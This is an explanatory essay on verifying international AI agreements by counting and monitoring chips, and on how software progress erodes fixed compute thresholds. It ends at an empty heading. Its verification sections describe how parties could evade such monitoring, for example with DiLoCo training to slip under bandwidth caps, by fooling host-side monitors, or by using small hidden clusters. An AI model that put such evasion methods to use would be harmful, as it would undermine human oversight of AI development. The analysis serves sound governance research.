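# Software-only AI progress and the compute-based verification of AI agreements

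## How an AI agreement would be verified by counting chips

Compute-based verification is a proposed way to check whether countries are complying with an international agreement on AI. Inspectors would count the specialised chips that AI development needs, monitor what those chips do, and compare the size of each large project with an agreed limit. The aim, as in nuclear inspections, is that each party can have justified confidence that the others are complying without having to trust them. A known weakness is that AI systems improve through better software as well as more chips, and counting chips does not detect better software.

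AI developers work with compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system. Algorithms are the methods, such as the model's structure and the procedure that adjusts it, and data is the material the model learns from. Training uses compute to adjust a model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) until the model performs well. Inference uses compute to run the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs.

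Better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. To put hardware and software on one scale, researchers use a quantity called effective compute:

E = A × C

C is the physical compute of the training run in FLOP, and A is the gain in software efficiency since a base year in which A equals 1. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP in the base year, so E is also 10^24. Some years later, when software is four times as efficient, another run of 10^24 FLOP gives E = 4 × 10^24, and a developer could match the old model with 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. An inspector who measures only C would see no difference between the two runs of 10^24 FLOP, and would think the model from the smaller run was much weaker than it is. The formula is a simplification, since some software improvements help large runs more than small ones.

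### Why chips

Inspectors measure compute because the alternatives look worse. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, compared compute with other things an agreement could track. Electric power has so many other uses that tracking it would intrude on much besides AI. Algorithms and data are easy to hide because they take up almost no physical space. AI chips are specialised, and frontier developers need thousands of them in buildings with a large power supply. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also puts necessity first among the arguments for compute, since AI systems are expected to rely on it more as their abilities widen.

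Few firms make the chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processors in them. Two or three companies dominate the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a type of lithography machine that advanced processors require. These figures come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has an emerging supply chain of its own, but they still think inspectors could monitor existing production.

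Consumer hardware is, for now, a poor way to evade chip counting. As Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out, if someone combines hundreds of ordinary chips to replace one AI chip, communication delays and memory limits make each small chip far less useful than its raw speed suggests.

### From finding the chips to checking a training run

The MIRI draft is stricter than most proposals, and it is a useful example because it includes specific numbers, which Scher and colleagues describe as best guesses. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress, possibly for decades, towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). Existing AI models would stay in use.

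The coalition would begin with existing chips. Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each country would have to locate its larger clusters of AI chips and hand over a register of their location, type and quantity, with serial numbers where it has them. To find the chips, governments could search sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres, look for unusual power consumption, and order owners to report. Foreign inspectors would accompany the process, and intelligence agencies would look for chips missing from the register. Scher and colleagues reject tracking only newly made chips, even though this would be politically easier and new chips would soon outnumber old ones. They argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of chips outside the system, not their share of the world's stock.

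Larger clusters are easier to find. The draft measures cluster size in H100-equivalents, each with the computing power of one Nvidia H100 (989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision). Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with around 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

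New chips would be easier to track than existing ones. Inspectors would follow them from the fabrication of memory and processors through packaging, testing and server assembly to a declared facility. Any plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. The coalition's council could also cap yearly production to prevent any country from stockpiling chips, leaving the agreement and racing ahead.

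The larger clusters then have to be in monitored sites. The draft sets the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they share a location, if links faster than 25 gigabits per second connect them, or if they work on the same job over a network. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building exceed the threshold. A large data centre can stay where it is and remain privately owned, under inspection, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers do. The chips have to be physically concentrated because their security is currently too weak for remote monitoring, and Scher and colleagues expect better mechanisms to take another two to five years to develop. The threshold of 16 is a compromise, since very few individuals own that much hardware and enforcement gets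 harder with every reduction, although the draft allows a lower limit, such as 8.

Verifying the MIRI draft means establishing how chips are being used as well as where they are. The main question is whether a monitored cluster is training a new model or running an old one, and network traffic can help answer it. In large-scale training, many copies of a model process different portions of the data. After each step, every copy has its own correction to the parameters, called a gradient, and the copies have to exchange these before the next step. Copies that only answer users' questions don't need to exchange anything. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, would require each unit of the cluster to send and receive on the order of 10^11 bytes per second, compared with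 roughly 10^6 for inference. A cap on the bandwidth between units should therefore stop training while leaving inference almost unaffected.

In a project that Scher supervised, researchers also tested a limit on traffic between two linked servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers. Text generation averaged about 10 kilobytes per second, and image generation, the most demanding kind of inference in the test, stayed near 700 kilobytes per second, so a limit of 1 megabyte per second separated training from inference. The researchers then simulated cheating with DiLoCo, a method in which each server trains alone for long stretches and shares its results only occasionally. With an exchange every 500 steps, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the exchanges still produced bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes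 per second, far above the limit.

This is encouraging but preliminary. The test used only four chips, far fewer than a data centre has, and the monitor was software on the inspected party's own machines, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin concede makes it trivial to fool. Changes in training methods are probably the more lasting problem. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, most of the computation is inference rather than conventional training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning, and they say bandwidth limits may not be effective against it.

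Last comes the comparison with a threshold. The MIRI draft sorts training runs by size:

| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |

For a run in the middle band, the developer submits the code, the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors for the United States and China must both be physically present and approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. They also check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list, which connects this step to the draft's separate restrictions on research. The last row of the table exists because dozens of models already exceed 10^24 FLOP. Many of these can be downloaded freely, so the coalition cannot stop people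 from using them, but it can try to stop anyone from improving them much.

The ban begins well below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the first model above 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed limit, was Grok-3, from the American company xAI, in February 2025. Scher and colleagues set the limit low as a buffer against software progress. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so they use FLOP as a proxy. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a proposal for a verification system, includes the objection that total training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, reveals too little to guard against covert development.

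### What 16 chips can do in a year

Clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents stay outside the monitored sites. The largest of these could do about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP of training in a year. Sixteen H100s have a peak speed of about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second at 16-bit precision, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Half the peak is a realistic if slightly optimistic figure for training, which gives 7.9 × 10^15 operations per second over the 31.5 million seconds in a year.

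An exempt cluster would thus pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 15 days and reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP in four years. Scher and colleagues give shorter times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 8-bit precision, at which an H100 works twice as fast. The draft counts 8-bit operations in full, so switching to them would not let a developer legally perform more operations. Scher and colleagues accept that people could exceed the lower threshold on undeclared chips, and rely on the higher one being impractical to reach. The limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models offers less protection, since 16 H100s would reach it in about five months at 16-bit precision.

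Such a cluster can perform 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, the same amount as in the earlier example. Once software is four times as efficient as it was when the coalition set its limits, a year of training on an exempt cluster can produce a model that would originally have required 10^24 FLOP.

### Six layers of verification

A party could cheat at several points in this chain. Baker and colleagues group the ways to cheat into false reports about known data centres, unreported work in known data centres, and hidden data centres (a party might also report a violation honestly and hope that nobody notices). A rational cheater would pick the route least likely to be detected, so the whole system is about as strong as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. If fully implemented, each layer would cover all of these routes by itself.

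| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip runs only approved system software and keeps records of its work for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but probably hackable; insecure chips may need replacement |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data between chips and check it against the declared work | Could suit existing chips; the taps and the analysis still need development |
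| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how much computing took place, and trusted computers rerun parts of the declared work | Could suit existing chips; technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Close to ready; success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents; success depends on how well people lie |
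| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and cyber operations | Already within states' powers; hard for third parties to check |

The layers that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to circumvent the three technical layers until research has made substantial progress. That research is advancing, most visibly on network taps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every wire that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. The taps compute hashes, short digital fingerprints, of everything that passes. An auditor can later demand the original data behind any hash, and if the operator substitutes other data, the hash will not match. In *Verification for International AI Governance*,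 Harack (2025) also expects that research done now would reduce the cost and the security concerns of a future agreement.

Baker and colleagues designed these layers to oversee projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but the MIRI draft's rule starts at 16 chips. A small project needs few people, so there may be no whistleblower, and its power use can fall within the sensors' margin of error. On-chip features and network taps might detect smaller violations, but only on chips that inspectors have already found. The six layers therefore give decent grounds for thinking that states could one day police large data centres, but little reason to think that anyone could police clusters of a few dozen chips.

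### Plan A

The main rival to the MIRI draft would pace AI development rather than halt it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and known as Plan A, is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes it, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down an estimated 98.5 percent of existing ones, and move them to licensed data centres that each side can audit. The monitoring equipment would take one to two years to prepare. Companies keep training more capable models inside these sites, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on making more advanced AI safe. Because the chips keep running and their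 number keeps growing, the plan needs a way to stop a party that suddenly breaks the deal. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains that American data centres are in Mongolia, Chinese ones are in Canada, and the chips stop unless the other side keeps sending a coded permission to continue. The same critique warns that if a violation takes several days to detect, an AI-driven surge in capabilities could be over before anyone cuts off the chips.

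### What the chain assumes

Both designs assume that training a dangerous model takes a large cluster. Searches work well for data centres with 10,000 chips and badly for clusters with fewer than 100, so any cluster they miss must be too small to train such a model. This assumption was reasonable in 2025, when frontier developers used many thousands of chips, but it depends on the software of that time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, and conclude that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if nothing interrupted the trend. Astral Codex Ten accepts that Plan A has the same limit. Once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, a deal between parties who distrust each other becomes impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

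The MIRI draft also assumes, based on their track record, that models trained below the threshold are safe. Models trained with around 10^22 FLOP had so far appeared innocuous, and Scher and colleagues did not expect dangerous models below 10^24 FLOP with the algorithms of mid-2025, which are now more than a year old. They believed that the agreement would have been technically sufficient at the time of writing, but warned that advances in capabilities or methods could undermine it. Baker and colleagues are more pessimistic. They think it is probably not viable to prevent violations at a fixed amount of compute indefinitely, and see verification mainly as a way to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

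The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change the thresholds and the permitted cluster size immediately if delay would pose a security risk. Such a change can stand for thirty days, after which the council has to agree to it. But software progress would push the permitted cluster size down from 16, and clusters of that size are already among the hardest to find.

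## How fast software reduces the compute a given capability needs

Estimates of software progress range from about 3× to 60× a year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. At 3× a year, a developer who needs 10^24 FLOP to reach some capability today will need a third of that in a year and a ninth in two years. A cluster of 16 H100s that is exempt under an agreement would need a fourfold gain to match a run of 10^24 FLOP. That gain takes 15 months at 3× a year and four months at 60×.

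Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that someone has already reached. Frontier progress is the rate at which better software raises the best capability anyone can get from a given amount of compute. Catch-up progress is probably faster, because a follower knows the capability is attainable and can train on the leader's outputs. It also matters more for a treaty, because inspectors need to know how soon a capability that takes a large, visible data centre today will be achievable on a cluster they can't find.

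### Lines through the cheapest models

The most direct way to measure catch-up progress is to pick a capability level and find the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. These models should lie roughly along a falling line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date. If the line drops by s orders of magnitude a year, the compute needed falls by a factor of 10^s each year. Researchers repeat this for many capability levels and average the slopes.

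MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applied the method to models from 2023 to 2025. It used compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. An average of the slopes, with subjective weights, was 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or about 60×, so the compute needed halved every two months. The median slope gave only 16×. MIRI's overall guess for the following year was 20×, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×, so 60× is better read as a high estimate.

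### Fitting an equation to all the models

The alternative is to fit an equation linking compute, capability and date to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did this for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), long the standard reference. They estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) summarises this result and gives a similar halving time of nine months for image recognition.

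A halving time of 8.4 months means a 2.7× reduction in compute each year, usually rounded to 3×. The original 95 percent interval converts to about 1.8× to 6.3× a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives 2× to 6×, citing a 2024 study. The 3× figure is now mostly of historical interest because its data stop in 2023 and it covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text.

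Newer models are harder to put into one equation because most benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale. The best models rose by 0.55 units a year on this scale, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They then assumed that

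C = k log F + b

The study used the equation C = k log F + b, where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute in FLOP, k is the capability gained per unit of log F, and b is the quality of the software. It estimated k by comparing models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same methods and data. Only three such families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's LLaMA, and their average k was 0.168. Using this value to calculate b for each leading model, the study found that b rose by 0.297 a year. For C to stay the same, k log F has to fall by the same amount, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year.

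The estimated rate depends heavily on k. LLaMA 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and a rate of 4× a year, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20×, because a lower k attributes less of the improvement to compute and more to software. Ho and colleagues also got 2.7× by estimating k from every model with known compute, and 20× from a plain regression on compute and release date. Lines drawn through the lowest-compute models on Ho and colleagues' own scale gave rates from 2× to 400×, with a median of 10×.

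Anson Ho, the first author of both papers, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 10 each year once all training compute is included, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

| Estimate | Data | Method | Yearly fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
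| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 231 language models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | Equation | 3× |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models on a combined scale of 38 benchmarks | Equation | 6× (1× to 50×) |
| Ho and colleagues | The same scale | Lines | 10× (2× to 400×) |
| MIRI | Models from 2023–2025 | Lines | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted mean) |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI | Published estimates | Judgement | 10× (2× to 50×) |

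Ho admits that the best guess could change from one day to the next. It is still the most useful figure for planning an agreement, because it covers recent models and its interval is wide enough to reflect the problems with the data. Simple comparisons also make an efficiency gain of several times a year believable. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on a broad test of knowledge. Ho converts that improvement into an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year.

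### Why the estimates disagree

Both methods require knowing each model's training compute, which developers often keep secret, so each trend line is based on only a handful of models. At one capability level, MIRI's line shows the compute needed falling by a factor of 30,000 a year, which Epoch AI's review treats as an obvious outlier. Comparing two models can be even more misleading. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would multiply efficiency by 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. A more plausible explanation for the gap between the two models is that OpenAI already had better software than xAI.

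The 2024 study also assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than estimated. Ho calls this potentially devastating for the 2024 estimate.

Most of the estimates also miss much of post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant or teach it to reason at length. Few developers publish how much compute they spend on it. The omission is serious because earlier work at Epoch AI put the gain from the first reasoning models at roughly 10× on some science and mathematics tests. But reasoning models also use far more compute for each answer, so a measure that counts only training compute understates how much they need.

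In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so they would record a gain of more than 30×, even though somebody first had to train the large model. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis to isolate the effect of the final training run. Including them changed the result only slightly, to 5× a year, but developers often don't disclose whether a model is distilled. For catch-up progress, it makes more sense to include distilled models, because a covert developer could train on the outputs of any downloadable model.

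Developers might also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which would make benchmark scores overstate progress on other tasks. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks on which leading laboratories had published results with those on which they had not. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, but this gap could easily be due to chance. The result is mildly reassuring, although a laboratory can train for a test without publishing its score.

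Another kind of study is hard to reconcile with the faster estimates. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest score developers could reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six tasks, limits estimated from earlier models still fitted later ones, with an error below 2 percent. In mathematics, the limit kept rising. If software improved by 10× a year on every kind of task, the limits should have risen on all six. Perhaps some of the tests were too easy to show the change, but progress may also have been much faster in the subjects developers focus on.

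### Why inference prices are a separate matter

Discussions of software progress often include the falling price of using AI, which is a different quantity. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by 5× to 10× a year between April 2024 and late 2025. To isolate the contribution of software, they looked only at models that anyone can download and run, because competition keeps profit margins on these low. After they divided out the fall in hardware prices, a decline of about 3× a year remained.

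Other studies report that the price of a given capability falls 9× to 900× a year. As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* explains, these figures reflect better software, but also cheaper hardware, changes in pricing and a tradeoff between training and inference. A developer can train a small model for much longer than usual so that it matches a bigger one that costs more to run. Cutting inference compute tenfold in this way takes roughly ten to a hundred times more training compute. The price of a capability can therefore fall while the training compute behind it rises, so prices are a poor guide to where a training threshold should be.

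### Gains that grow with the size of the run

At 10× a year, software would have become a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two models' algorithms don't look very different. Both are Transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017.

In a separate paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of the gains by experiment. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the differences were small. A newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) improved efficiency by 17 percent, a newer way of encoding word order improved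 it by 44 percent, and better learning-rate schedules improved it by less than 5 percent.

The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects of four of them gave a predicted gain of 3.43×, but undoing all four together showed a gain of only 1.33×. The experiments accounted for a gain of less than 10×, and other innovations from the literature for less than another factor of 10. The combined gain was therefore under 100×, compared with the 22,000× that the 2024 estimate implies between 2012 and 2023.

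Most of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues varied the size of the training run. They compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced in language models. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10^16 FLOP, which implies that it grows by a factor of about 2.6 whenever compute grows tenfold. If that rate held for the eight tenfold increases from 10^15 to 10^23 FLOP, the advantage would reach around 14,000×. Ho gets more than 20,000× by extending the curves fitted to the full data.

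A second innovation also helps large training runs more than small ones. Developers once followed a rule called Kaplan scaling, which put too much of any additional compute into larger models and too little into more data. Chinchilla scaling, which replaced it in 2022, increases both in equal proportion. The two rules differ little for the small runs on which researchers based Kaplan scaling, but they differ more as runs get larger.

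Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated both effects to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which they took as the frontier for 2025 from a long-run trend in notable models, though the largest actual runs were far bigger. At that scale, they estimated a total gain of 21,400× over an LSTM. Moving to Transformers contributed 846×, switching to Chinchilla scaling nearly 10×, and everything else together about 2.5×. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent innovations make up 91 percent of the total.

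If this is right, measured software progress can continue for years after researchers stop improving the software. Suppose developers keep one Transformer design and only train it with more compute each year. Their efficiency gain over an LSTM would rise by 63 percent a year, because the Transformer's advantage keeps growing, but their gain over an earlier Transformer would not rise. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, goes further and argues that the core learning algorithms have probably become less than 10× more efficient since 2018, excluding Transformers and Chinchilla scaling.

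Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was higher, about 4× a year. The essay objects that 4× a year would compound to 16,000× over seven years, and suggests that Amodei counted some gains twice. When a company buys more chips, for example, its engineers have to work hard to keep the larger cluster as busy as the old one, but the growth in compute already includes the gain from this work. The essay acknowledges that its author has no experience of training language models, and Amodei can see data that outsiders cannot, so the objection is far from decisive.

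The extrapolation also deserves some suspicion, because Gundlach and colleagues trained no LSTM with more than 10^17 FLOP and extended a straight line across more than five orders of magnitude to reach their conclusion about 10^23 FLOP. Hardly anyone has tried to tune LSTMs for large runs, and better settings might have narrowed the gap with Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data and left out reasoning models. Their total for 2012 to 2023 implies a rate of 2.23× a year and still differs from the 2024 estimate by a factor of three. The general finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale seems fairly solid, but the figure of 21,400× could be off by a lot.

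### How much comes from better data

Better data is the main alternative to the explanation based on scale. Developers trained early language models on lightly filtered web pages, but they now select and clean text carefully, pay experts to write it, and generate more with AI. Ho also points out that capabilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale.

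The most direct test is *pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on Dwarkesh Patel's website in 2026. The experimenters chose one public model design and one public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models using different combinations of design and data set, with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newer data reduced the compute needed by 12.0×, and the newer designs by 3.7×. Together they reduced it by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years.

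This is well below 3× a year, for reasons the experimenters give. Their runs were too small to benefit from innovations that help mainly at scale, and they did not test synthetic data (text generated by AI). They also did not measure coding or advanced problem-solving, where newer data might have helped much more. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute nearly all the progress to the Transformer, because they started from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer.

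Another small-scale comparison supports this. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and a recent open-source program called nanochat can train a model that matches it on tests of reasoning and knowledge for $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a rough guess at the sources of this 600× saving: 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from tuning the program to the chips and 8× from data. By that estimate, the gains other than hardware come to a little under 2× a year, which shows how modest yearly gains can add up to a large fall in cost.

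Gains from better data may shrink with scale, whereas the Transformer's grow. The experimenters think small models benefit most from careful data selection because they have little capacity to waste, while a large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text without much harm. If so, filtering would help most in the small runs that inspectors are least likely to notice. The gains from filtering can't continue forever, since it only selects the best of a finite stock of text, and it is unclear how far synthetic data can extend that stock.

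### What a freeze on compute would slow

If better software helps large training runs more than small ones, freezing training compute would slow AI progress more than the equation used by Ho and colleagues implies. In that equation, the best models improve by 0.55 units each year, and software alone adds about 0.3 of those units, so progress would continue at more than half its previous speed after a freeze. The equation assumes that better software helps runs of every size equally, an assumption Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test.

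*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme alternative. Better algorithms raise capabilities in proportion to their quality A only while training compute T is greater than A. Once A exceeds T, capabilities stop at T² however good the algorithms become. Under this model, a compute freeze would eventually halt progress, and even a leap in algorithms from automated research would achieve little until someone had accumulated more compute. Reality is presumably somewhere between the two models. Small covert projects would be especially disadvantaged, since a run of 10^23 FLOP gains little from an innovation that helps only at 10^26.

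However, scale-dependence is a much weaker objection to the estimates of catch-up progress. The 2024 study covered a period in which the field adopted Transformers and then trained them with ever more compute, so its estimate could easily count gains from scale as gains from new ideas. MIRI's lines compare recent models with one another, and training compute falls along each line. Transformers' growing advantage over LSTMs cannot produce that pattern. Data, distillation and post-training are more likely causes, and they could keep producing progress on small clusters during a freeze.

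*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that a long limit on compute might also lead researchers to develop algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. We can't estimate how well this would work from a past freeze, because compute for the largest models has been growing about 5× a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Ho and colleagues found that capability rose by a median of about 0.4 units a year among models with similar training compute, but developers of the later models could learn from much larger ones that others had trained in the meantime.

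A freeze would gradually remove that source of help. Distillation lets a small model approach the abilities of its teacher, and the best available teacher would stop improving. A covert project could probably keep reducing the compute it needs to reproduce capabilities that existed when the freeze began. To go beyond them, it would have to advance the frontier itself, so recent catch-up rates probably overstate how quickly it could reach new capabilities.

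## When a fixed compute threshold stops working

A compute limit that stays the same gets weaker every year, and a little arithmetic shows roughly how long it lasts. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes D FLOP today and that software progress divides this amount by a factor g each year. After t years the model takes D/g^t FLOP. An actor who can perform at most U FLOP can train it once D/g^t has fallen to U, which happens after t years, where

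t = ln(D/U) / ln(g)

Nobody knows the true value of D, so this example uses 10^26 FLOP, a size that developers first passed in early 2025. Running 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft exempts, for a year gives a U of 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. D/U is then 400. At a rate of 3× a year, the time is ln(400)/ln(3) = 5.99/1.10, or about 5.5 years.

One consumer graphics card provides much less compute. If a good one sustains 10^14 operations per second, it performs about 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. The table also includes a declared training run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

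| Training budget | U in FLOP | Years at 3× | Years at 10× | Years at 60× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared run at the limit | 10^24 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 16 H100s for a year | 2.5 × 10^23 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| One consumer card for a year | 3.2 × 10^21 | 9.4 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

These are the dates when a run could start, and on the two smaller budgets the run then takes a year. If the dangerous model needs ten times more compute than the estimate D, the wait grows by only 2.1 years at 3× a year and by one year at 10×. The uncertainty about g matters more, since the range from 3× to 60× a year changes every wait by a factor of almost four.

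### Why small clusters might have to wait longer

The formula assumes that g is constant and that the actor can use the best software available. It also leaves out memory. This makes the consumer card's row the least realistic, because the card can't hold a large model. The most doubtful assumption is that improvements found in large training runs work equally well in small ones.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) warned in *Algorithmic progress in language models* against using their trend in this way. The trend implied a 22,000× gain when compounded over nine years, but they had not directly observed even a 10,000× gain in their data. They also did not find compelling evidence that all the modern innovations together would let an extremely small model match a much larger one. Gundlach and colleagues later estimated that at 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20× in a decade,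 less than the 32× that Moore's law implies for hardware.

But an exempt cluster of 16 H100s can already benefit from the Transformer and the other innovations that help mainly at scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the typical notable model of 2023 was trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the cluster can perform almost 20 times as much in a year. It is unclear whether future innovations will help only in much larger runs.

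The Transformer can serve as a rough model of how scale-dependence affects the timetable. Its advantage over the older LSTM design shrinks by a factor of about 2.6 for each tenfold cut in compute. Suppose that g describes progress in runs of 10^26 FLOP and that future improvements shrink in the same way. A run 400 times smaller would then get about a twelfth of the gain. The exempt cluster would therefore need the gain in large runs to reach 4,800× instead of 400×, which takes 7.7 years at 3× a year, 3.7 years at 10× and 2.1 years at 60×. Each wait is about 40 percent longer than it would be without scale-dependence, which helps, but a fixed threshold would still stop working.

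A limit on compute could also reduce g itself. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an innovation of this kind may look unimpressive in small tests, so researchers without large clusters could overlook it.

### Two ways for the threshold to fail

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI argues that a training threshold works only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and any model that developers can train below the threshold is harmless. Software progress threatens both conditions.

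The second condition would probably fail first. With the illustrative numbers, if software improved 3× a year, a declared run just under 10^24 FLOP could produce the dangerous model after 4.2 years, more than a year before an exempt cluster could begin training one. Inspectors would at least be present at the declared run, and the MIRI draft lets them demand copies of a model during training and order a pause if its capabilities look worrying. Scher and colleagues also want the coalition to test models from these medium-sized runs, partly to learn how much software is improving despite the restrictions and when to lower the limits.

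This only works if inspectors notice in time, and a mistake would be hard to undo. Barnett notes that the parameters of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and that ordinary training already leaves many copies on different machines. No government could currently prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. If the model were dangerous, inspectors would then have to monitor inference as well as training.

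When an exempt cluster can train a dangerous model, there is no declared run to pause and no inspector on site. The coalition then has to find smaller clusters and monitor them too. Barnett thinks compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if progress continued until a single consumer graphics card could train such a model. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, which seems right, because governments can't confiscate a published method the way they can confiscate chips.

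### Why a jump is worse than a steady decline

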